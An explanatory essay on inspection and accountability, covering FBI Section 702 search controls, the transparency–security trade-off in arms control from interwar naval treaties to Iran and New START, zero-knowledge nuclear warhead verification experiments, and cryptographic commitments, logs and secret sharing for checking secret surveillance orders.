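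Defenders of Section 702 often point out that it contributed to 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. This strongly supports collecting foreigners' communications, but has little bearing on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search them for information about an American. A better argument against requiring a warrant is that it could keep the FBI from helping victims. If foreign hackers are attacking a hospital, the FBI may want to search for the hospital's name in order to warn it, but could hardly show probable cause when the hospital has done nothing wrong. A warrant rule could exempt such searches or let the victim consent to them.

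The evidence is best for **controls built into the software**. Searches fell sharply as soon as the FBI excluded Section 702 data by default, and the court saw no other apparent explanation. **Approval for batches of searches** also has good support. Batches produced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 to 2021, but DOJ had found only two that failed the legal test in the roughly two years after lawyers began approving every batch. **Written reasons** probably also helped, but they began at the same time as other reforms, so nobody can separate the effects. One FBI office has required reasons and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches since 2023, including those for foreigners, and its staff say the burden is reasonable.

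The effect of outside review can't be measured against a comparison group, but such review exposed the violations that led to nearly all the other reforms, so cutting the reviewers now that error rates are low would be a mistake. The inspection game predicts the temptation to do so. The effect of requiring a second approval is harder to judge because the FBI kept no record of refusals, although former deputy director Paul Abbate did refuse several sensitive searches.

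## Inspection between rival states

An American who believes the FBI has searched their messages unlawfully can at least go to court. A state that admits a rival's inspectors can't rely on that remedy, because no court can force another state to obey. It has to protect itself through the terms it accepts beforehand, and by refusing further inspections if those terms fail. The danger is also greater, since an inspector who learns how a weapons plant is guarded may report to a government that is considering bombing it.

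### How much a state can afford to show

States spent about 2.2% of the world's output on weapons in 2016 to keep up with each other, when a mutual limit could have left them just as safe and richer. Such deals are rare, and the usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect it.

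Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections reveal too much, a problem they call the *transparency–security trade-off*. Inspectors who want to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles have to walk around it, and they learn where its radars and weak points are. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it makes an attack attractive, and often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

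Their model has two states. One can offer its rival a generous settlement, attack it, or start an arms race. The rival decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. Secret arming costs money and may not work at the first attempt. The deal ends if the first state catches the rival arming or the new weapons appear.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deal is worth 100 to the rival. A secret programme costs 10 and has a 20% chance of producing weapons before the next check, and success would leave the rival 350 better off than getting caught. Cheating brings an average gain of 0.2 × 350 − 10 = 60. The rival loses the deal if the programme succeeds, because the weapons become known, or if it fails but someone detects it. If d is the chance of detection, the expected loss is 100 × (0.2 + 0.8d). This reaches 60 when d is 50%, so monitoring has to detect at least half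 of such attempts to remove the gain from cheating.

There is also an upper limit on how much access a state will allow its rival. More access makes an attack by the monitoring state more likely to succeed, and at some point that state would do better to attack than to keep the deal.

| | Detected without inspectors | Detection needed | Most the rival can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
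| Easy to see from outside | 60% | 50% | – | Deal without inspectors |
| Inspectors learn little else | 30% | 50% | 70% | Deal with inspectors |
| Inspectors learn a lot else | 30% | 50% | 40% | No deal |

In this model, if inspections revealed only whether the rival was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the cheating, because the two sides could keep adding inspectors. When they can't agree, it is because the monitoring state can't credibly promise to ignore what else it learns, not because of mistrust alone.

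### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. The naval treaties needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about one "from one source or another".

Aircraft were much harder, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. (Any US–Chinese agreement on AI would meet a similar problem, since the same chips serve civilian and military users.) France insisted on inspections, and Allied inspectors had already shown in defeated Germany that they could tell civil from military aviation. But Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried about what Japan might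 learn about its defences in the Philippines.

The superpowers faced the same choice. A 1951 CIA report observed that thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later led to the SALT I agreements of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without its permission.

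Satellites couldn't reliably count the medium-range missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished, because the missiles moved around on trucks, often at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into American plants that held stealth technology.

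The two governments agreed on a narrower solution in which inspectors would watch the gates of a single missile factory on each side. The Americans designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Some cheating would remain possible, but both governments accepted that risk. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

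These cases fit the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman picked them for variety rather than at random. The arms races in their three cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of it. The INF case also shows how much depends on perception. The Soviet factories held the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but the situation had changed, partly because the leaders had a different view of how much those secrets mattered.

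### American intelligence inside UNSCOM

Coe and Vaynman's third case is Iraq, where the monitors' own conduct did much to undermine the inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check all of these except the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had few staff of its own, so governments lent it experts, and the United States supplied a U-2 spy plane.

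The inspectors needed intelligence because Iraq lied to them. It hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, and Coe and Vaynman write that much of the truth came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. From 1996, with their chairman's approval, inspectors secretly recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security units during surprise visits to find out who was moving what. American, British and Israeli intelligence helped them. The recording was arguably within UNSCOM's mandate, since its purpose was to find weapons.

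Iraq's Special Security Organisation was responsible both for hiding weapons and for keeping Saddam alive. Anyone who eavesdropped on it to find missiles also learned how Saddam travelled and who guarded him. At the time, the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to reporters that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on UNSCOM inspection teams. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. The equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications, and the paper's sources said that UNSCOM's leaders didn't know about it.

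Other parts are disputed:

- **Who controlled the eavesdropping.** Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, says that the United States took over UNSCOM's own listening operation that year and passed back only what it chose. UNSCOM's chairman at the time, Richard Butler, denied letting anyone use the inspections for spying.
- **The 1996 coup attempt.** Ritter also alleges that CIA operatives on an inspection team were supporting a coup planned for the same month. Coe and Vaynman say only that the CIA "reportedly" used visits to coordinate with plotters.
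- **The bombing of December 1998.** American and British aircraft struck the security units that inspectors had been studying, among other targets. Nobody has shown publicly how much of the targeting came from inspections.

UNSCOM's inspectors left just before that bombing, and Iraq didn't let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan. Inspections resumed only in November 2002, after almost four years. In the meantime American agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. In fact Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it meant to restart them once sanctions ended.

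Iraq began obstructing inspections in 1991, when it had real weapons to hide, so spying wasn't the original cause. But spying may explain why the obstruction continued. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, point out that almost all the obstructed visits were to sensitive places such as palaces and security offices. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because one would also expect to find hidden weapons there. The captured tapes of Saddam's meetings are more convincing, because they record him and his officials privately discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

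I would not go as far as Coe and Vaynman, who write that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected lifting sanctions once Iraq complied on weapons, and a 1998 law made it US policy to support Saddam's removal. Even a completely transparent Iraq might not have received much in return.

### Iran after the strikes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs inspections, called *safeguards*, in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, to make sure their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, the agency's 35-nation board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, in June 2025 to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites.

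On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. Within 12 days they had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In late June Iran suspended cooperation under a new law, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

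The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, but Iran has never let them into the bombed ones. A second war began in February 2026. A deal that June would have required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections were "going to happen". An Iranian deputy foreign minister replied that this depended on a final agreement and an end to sanctions, according to PBS's *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*. Fighting resumed within weeks.

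By November 2026 the agency had lost track of the most important parts of Iran's nuclear programme. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Grossi has said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Iran hasn't said what happened to the uranium. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%.

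Iran makes several arguments for keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" and that treaty law allows a state to suspend obligations it can't perform. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, also accused the agency's staff of politically influenced reporting. In that speech he didn't accuse inspectors of having supplied targets for the earlier strikes. In November, however, Iran argued that they might do so in future, because the United States sits on the board and will learn what they find, and nothing guarantees that it won't use the information "for further attacks" (The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran also pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

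The agency replies that access is a legal obligation and that its inspectors can return at short notice. It calls the gap in its knowledge a "proliferation concern" and has suggested that Iran readmit inspectors through "technical and gradual measures", according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany add, citing Grossi, that no technical reason prevents access.

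The claim that inspection is physically impossible is hard to accept, because President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran would submit to verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. That makes access a bargaining chip. The fear of attack is much more credible, since the country that would read the inspectors' reports has bombed these sites and is at war with Iran.

Iran is also a harder case than Iraq. In principle, UNSCOM could have done its job without revealing Saddam's travel habits. But inspectors have to know where Iran's uranium is to verify it, and an attacker needs the same information. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), by Vaynman alone, calls the trade-off "immutable" in such cases, because no improvement in inspection technique can separate the two uses. Diluting the uranium or sending it abroad would help more than a better confidentiality rule, because it would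 leave less worth bombing. A state that wanted to build a bomb in secret would behave much as Iran is behaving, and outsiders cannot rule out that Iran wants to do so.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. After the board did the same in 2006, the Council eventually imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto any action, so the Council is unlikely to respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

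### Terms that make inspection bearable

Rivals have nevertheless inspected each other for decades, and their agreements share some practical protections.

**Equal inspection rights** give each side a reason not to abuse its access. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. This **quota** limited how much either could learn and prevented harassment through constant visits. If American inspectors abused their access in Russia, Russian inspectors could do the same in America. Iran can't respond this way because it can't send inspectors to the United States or Israel. Even with equal numbers of inspections, a closed society reveals more with each visit, because outsiders knew less about it to begin with.

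Both superpowers also accepted that inspection teams would include intelligence staff, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes. They limited what those staff could see rather than trying to keep them out.

**Agreed equipment** is one way to limit what inspectors learn. New START specified which instruments inspectors could bring and let the host examine the instruments on arrival. The host could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. Inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that an object the host declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. Checking that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design takes more elaborate methods.

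The host has to trust the equipment too, since it could contain something like the listening devices in UNSCOM's camera system. Vaynman stresses that limits on a sensor help only if the monitoring state can demonstrate them, but showing how a sensor works may give away some of its owner's technology.

**Managed access** applies the same idea to a whole site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

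When inspectors come to a military laboratory to investigate an allegation that it holds nerve agent, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can insist that inspectors test samples only for chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so that they don't learn the recipe for a new rocket fuel. It can also limit them to some of the rooms, as long as the inspectors choose which. If the nerve agent is in one of 20 rooms and they pick five, they have a 25% chance of finding it, and the host can't know beforehand which rooms they will pick. Where the host denies access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

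British officials tried out such methods at their own sensitive sites in the late 1980s, before the treaty existed. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how managed access would work in a serious dispute. The United States has also weakened challenge inspections with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds, which the treaty doesn't allow.

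**Confidentiality rules** limit how information is shared after an inspection. Staff of the organisation that runs the chemical inspections sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and share information only with colleagues who need it. A state can object in advance to particular inspectors. Such rules protect commercial secrets reasonably well, but a secrecy agreement won't much deter a government that has planted an officer on the team. The rules are also weak where member states receive the results. Reuters and the Associated Press both obtained the IAEA's confidential November report on Iran on the day it went to members.

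### Three inspections or seven

Even with these protections, someone has to decide how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect an underground explosion from far away but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some suspicious sites.

The Americans had asked for about 20 inspections a year and came down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspections as a cover for spying and offered two or three. He believed an American negotiator had already indicated that this would be enough, which the Americans denied. Neither side moved further on the number, even though they hadn't agreed what an inspection would consist of.

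It is easy to calculate roughly what the difference was worth. Suppose a state hides five tests among a year's suspicious tremors, inspectors choose sites at random, and a visit always identifies a test. The chance of catching at least one is:

| | 70 suspicious tremors a year | 20 suspicious tremors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 inspections | 20% | 60% |
| 7 inspections | 42% | 92% |

Better instruments would have helped more than extra inspections, since three visits among 20 tremors are more likely to catch a cheat than seven among 70. Whether 42% is enough depends on how much a cheat could gain, which the table doesn't show. Someone who thought that five small underground tests would hardly affect the balance of power could accept 20%, because a cheat would risk a great deal for very little, but anyone who thought the tests might produce a decisive weapon would want far more than 42%. President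 Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where sceptics thought that seven inspections were already too few.

Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, later proposed that verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. This standard is more useful than requiring certainty, but people still have to judge which violations are significant and how fast they could respond.

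In August 1963 the two sides settled for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect them without inspectors. The dispute over four inspections a year was probably not the only obstacle to a full ban, but it helped keep underground tests legal, and both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

### When rivals accept intrusive terms

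Rivals that have refused inspection for years sometimes suddenly accept it, even though the secrets at stake change slowly. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman attributes these shifts to domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes a state less predictable.

Doubt about a rival's intentions makes inspections easier to accept if the alternative is certainty that it will cheat. Suppose a deal with intrusive inspections brings a gain of 10 if the rival is honest and a loss of 5, mostly from exposed secrets, if it tries to cheat. A government that is 90% sure the rival will cheat expects to lose 3.5 and refuses. If a change of leadership reduces that to 50%, it expects to gain 2.5. It still needs strong monitoring, because the rival may well cheat and a successful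 violation could be disastrous. Vaynman calls this path *risking*. States that trusted each other and relied on informal understandings respond to doubt differently. They *hedge* by putting the understanding in writing and adding light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

Her opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, while Soviet officials were studying Reagan's political troubles at home. In the earlier account, the treaty became possible because negotiators found safer ways to inspect. The uncertainty also played a part, because it gave both sides a reason to look for the sensor that made inspection less dangerous. One case can't show whether the uncertainty or the sensor mattered more.

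Vaynman's claim is about averages, and volatility can also bring to power a leader who abandons agreements. Germany and Japan both abandoned the naval limits after political changes in the 1930s.

New START shows how an agreement on intrusive inspections can break down. American and Russian inspectors made 328 visits under the treaty before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The following February, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. One of his reasons was that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases, with Western help according to Putin, and Americans were now asking to inspect such bases. The war had made it more dangerous for Russia to show them.

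Russia said that it would keep to New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but the US State Department reported that it could no longer determine whether Russia had done so throughout 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Satellite images can still show how many silos, submarines and bombers there are, but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

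## Checking compliance without revealing secrets

New START let inspectors count a missile's warheads while they were covered. A treaty on destroying warheads would also have to verify that each warhead is real, because a state could hand over a convincing fake and keep the weapon. Inspectors could expose a fake by measuring its plutonium and imaging its interior, but the same measurements would reveal the design of a real warhead. Many people also think the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing these measurements, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

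### The information barrier

The oldest way to check compliance without revealing secrets is to use a device that takes the secret measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* calls this an *information barrier*. Britain and Norway agreed on a design and built two prototypes in 2009, one in each country (UK government (2012)). They tested the idea on cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, to avoid handling weapon secrets.

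The host has to be sure that the device won't leak the measurement, because a dishonest inspector could have hidden a memory chip in it. The inspector has to be sure that the device won't show green for a fake, because the host usually stores it between inspections and, if dishonest, could have altered it to show green on command. Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the host's check *certification* and the inspector's check *authentication* in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

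Both checks are very hard with modern electronics. A chip may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small to see with X-ray imaging. The inspector also can't take the device home after the visit, because it may still hold the secret measurement.

The two sides also have to agree on what the device should look for. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a system that would confirm only a few *attributes*, such as the presence of plutonium and a minimum mass. But once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows which fakes will pass. A stricter method compares each object with a warhead already known to be genuine. That requires a much more detailed measurement, so a leak would do more harm.

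### Marbles in buckets

A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids the problem by never producing the secret measurement. Glaser and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and in each pair she puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If the two buckets in each of those pairs match, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets.

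If both buckets now hold 1,340 marbles, Bob can be fairly confident that the bags match. He can't work out what was in the bags, because he doesn't know what was in those buckets before.

If one bag is 20 marbles short, Alice could try to cheat by preparing one pair in which one bucket has 20 extra. This works only if Bob leaves that pair uncounted, which gives her a one-in-ten chance.

### The warhead protocol

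In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston replace the buckets with *bubble detectors* to inspect warheads. These are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics to tamper with, and bubbles from a second exposure add to those from the first.

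During the inspection, a beam of neutrons passes through an object and into an array of these detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form an image of the interior. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the *complement* of the image a genuine warhead would produce. The two sides have agreed on a total of, say, 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would record with nothing in the beam. The host preloads 400 bubbles where a genuine warhead would add 600, and 150 where it would add 850. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform reading.

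The host could cheat by preparing a special preload for a fake. Suppose the fake adds 700 bubbles at a point where the genuine warhead adds 600. The host brings one detector with 400 bubbles, meant for the genuine reference warhead, and another with 300, meant for the fake. The inspector, who can't see the preloads, decides at random which detector goes with which object.

| Inspector's choice | Reference warhead | Fake |
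|---|---|---|
| As the host hoped | 400 + 600 = 1,000 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 |
| The other way round | 300 + 600 = 900 | 400 + 700 = 1,100 |

The host therefore gets caught half the time. If the host prepares new detectors for each round and the inspector makes a new random choice, the fake has a 1 in 4 chance of surviving two rounds and a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten. Preloading both detectors with 350 wouldn't help, because the readings would then be 950 and 1,050 whichever way the inspector chose. On a single detector, a difference of 50 from the expected 1,000 could be random variation, but not across a large array or after several repeats.

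Random noise can also reveal the secret. Neutrons arrive irregularly, so a detector that averages 1,000 bubbles will typically be off by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the host preloaded exactly 400 every time, only the 600 bubbles from the warhead would vary, and the readings would scatter by about 24. After many measurements, an inspector could use that scatter to work out the secret 600. So the preload has to vary randomly too, which happens naturally if the host also makes it with neutrons.

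The finished reading is then random scatter around a number the inspector already knew. She could have generated equally good data herself, so she learns nothing about the design from the reading. But this holds only if the host is honest and careful. If the host presents a fake or prepares the detector badly, the reading contains a pattern that reveals information about the preload.

### What the 2016 experiment found

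In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method on aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles at each position. Of the five test objects, one was identical to the reference.

| Test object | Chance of a reading this uneven if the objects matched |
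|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
| Cubes swapped left to right | practically zero |
| One steel cube added | practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method clearly caught the three bigger changes. The smallest would fail a test that rejects results below 5% but pass one that rejects only results below 1%, so Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement for differences this small. They used no nuclear material and tested only one orientation and one neutron energy.

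The host had worked out the preloads from only ten images of the reference, and the error in those images could still reveal some information after many inspections. More images would reduce that error.

Other leaks are harder to prevent. *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory) reviewed the protocol before the experiment. If the warhead is slightly out of line with the detectors, its internal edges show up as a strip of high counts beside a strip of low ones. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the entire preload, which is the warhead's image in reverse. The inspector will also want proof that the equipment rejects fakes, but a demonstration with a fake would reveal part of the preload.

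Marleau and colleagues suggest tipping all the detectors into a box before anyone counts them. The inspector could still see that some counts were wrong, but not where in the warhead they came from. They weren't sure that this would prevent every leak of information.

Repetition is also much slower than in ordinary cryptography, where a computer can repeat a challenge in seconds. The Sandia group expected each measurement to take between tens of minutes and hours. At one hour each, ten rounds on one warhead and one reference would take 20 hours. Testing several warheads at once is more efficient. With nine warheads and one reference, a host who submits nine fakes has a one-in-ten chance that the inspector pairs every preload as the host hoped. Allowing for a 10% chance that a wrong pairing passes anyway, Philippe and colleagues estimated a 19% chance of escaping detection per round.

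### The neutron-beam work of 2026

The Princeton experiment used fast neutrons, which can't easily distinguish isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses). Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, warn that a host could therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with depleted uranium, which is easy to get. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses slower neutrons instead, because each isotope absorbs these at its own particular energies. Neutrons with less energy take longer to reach the detector, so the group can tell from arrival times which energies were absorbed.

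In an earlier test, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) recorded the whole spectrum of arrival times and rejected objects with the wrong composition after measuring each for about five minutes. But a whole spectrum contains so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is secret.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a circuit that counts neutrons only during agreed windows of a few millionths of a second and shows the count on a row of lights. The circuit has no software or microprocessor. It consists of about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, that are big enough for either side to X-ray or take apart. The raw signal passes through only 15 of them.

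They compared highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead part, with depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. One window covered neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs, and the other covered neutrons that neither sample absorbs strongly. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium. The difference is about six standard deviations, so it was almost certainly not due to chance.

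The inspector sees these counts, not just a pass or fail result, so the method isn't strictly zero-knowledge. More uranium-235 gives a lower ratio, so if only the warhead were in the beam, the ratio would reveal how much it contains. The host therefore adds a foil of secret thickness, and the inspector can at most estimate the total for foil and warhead together. The foil has to stay the same while the inspector compares the reference with the test object. But if the host reused it after turning the objects to a new angle, the inspector could compare the angles and learn about the shape, so Engel and Danagoulian changed the foil for each angle.

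This was also an easy test, since the two samples were at opposite extremes of enrichment. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tried the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape, and their main result uses only the two days when the neutron source was stable.

The detector, cables and power supply need checking too. One proposal is for the inspectors to bring several copies of the equipment and let the host take apart all but two. With ten copies, Kowitt and colleagues' formula gives a 2.2% risk of undetected tampering, which is the chance that, if two copies were altered, those are the two left over. A single altered copy would escape inspection 20% of the time, so a host who fears that one bad device could leak the design should ask for many more than ten.

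### Everything rests on the reference warhead

These methods show only that two objects match. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the objects a host presents could match because each is equivalent to an empty container. The comparison requires at least one to be a real warhead, and the measurements can't establish which one is.

The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a missile on active duty. Inspectors arrive unannounced at a base and choose a missile at random, and both sides then guard the warhead on its way to the test site. Hecla and Danagoulian argue that this warhead should be real because the country's nuclear deterrent depends on it. A host with fakes on 4 of its 400 missiles would have a 1% chance that the inspectors chose one. To have an even chance, it would need fakes on 200, which would disarm half its force. Inspectors can make cheating harder still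 by taking several warheads and comparing them.

That is a good argument, but it covers only the moment of selection. The Princeton protocol needs the reference for each later inspection, so the inspector must be sure, perhaps for years, that nobody has swapped it. The host has to let foreigners help guard a working nuclear weapon. Each design also needs its own reference, and retired types may no longer be on any missile. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) calls the problem an open question, because solving it requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

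Princeton University (2016) also said its experiment left open how to select and confirm the reference, and whether anyone could safely fire neutrons at actual warheads. No state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state, so nobody knows whether governments would accept either step.

### Commitments and append-only logs

The same kinds of methods can also check the monitor. A police force has good reasons to hide a current investigation, but the secrecy also hides abuse. Two simple tools let the force keep the investigation secret for now while preventing it from changing its account later.

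A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope on a public table. Nobody can read the contents, and the person who sealed it can't swap them. To make one, a computer adds a long random number to a document and computes a hash of the result. This kind of hash changes if even one letter of the document does, unlike the hashes used to match photos. To reveal the contents, the owner publishes the document and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the original. If no random number were added, a suspect could guess the contents by computing the hash of "search Maria's email" and looking for a match.

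An *append-only log* is a public record where people can add entries but nobody can delete them. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link. Outsiders have to keep copies, because otherwise whoever runs the log could rewrite the whole chain.

Together, the two tools would stop an agency from backdating an approval. If it posted a commitment to its reasons before a search, it couldn't invent better ones after a complaint.

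### Checking court orders that nobody may read

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system of this kind for American surveillance orders. To get someone's emails from a company, police often need an order from a judge. Courts often seal these orders so that the suspect doesn't find out, and then forget to unseal them. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, affecting 57,392 accounts, and the public could see little beyond such totals.

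In the proposed system, everyone involved posts to one public log:

1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police send their request to the company and post a commitment to the request. They add a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the judge's order, for example that both name the same email address.
3. The company checks the judge's digital signature and the police's entry before it hands over the data. It then posts a commitment to what it handed over, with a proof that this matches the order.
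4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the commitment and can check that the order is the original one.

Until then, a member of the public who reads the log learns that some order exists and that some request matched it, but not whose emails the police wanted. If the link between the two entries would reveal too much, the police can prove that their request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without showing which. In tests, the slowest proofs took a couple of minutes to produce and about a third of a second to check.

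This would make it harder to forge judges' signatures, which a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 was accused of doing to spy on a love interest for about a year. A forger would need the judge's secret signing key, and a forged order would have no matching entry from a judge.

The courts could also publish totals without any judge revealing individual figures. Each judge splits a number into random-looking *shares* and sends one to each of 12 appeal courts. The example below uses two judges and three courts, and keeps only the last two digits of every sum.

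| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (7 orders) | 41 | 88 | 78 | 207 → 07 |
| Judge B (5 orders) | 63 | 19 | 23 | 105 → 05 |
| Each court's total | 04 | 07 | 01 | 12 |

Each court sees only meaningless numbers, but the courts' totals add up to the correct 12 orders. As long as one court keeps its shares secret, the others can't work out any judge's figure. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds.

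### Splitting a key

Shares can also protect the key to encrypted data, so that no single official can decrypt the data. In the simplest version, every holder must contribute a share. In a *threshold* version, any three of five holders might be enough, while two together learn nothing. Apple's photo-scanning plan also used a threshold, but it was a number of matching photos instead of people.

The right threshold depends on whether misuse or loss is the greater worry. Say each holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of losing the share:

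| Arrangement | Corrupt holders can open the data | Nobody can open the data |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 10% | 10% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| Any three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring three of five holders is on both counts much safer than relying on one person, but only if the holders are independent. Five officials who answer to the same minister may all give in to the same pressure. Britain's double lock failed for a related reason in the MI5 case.

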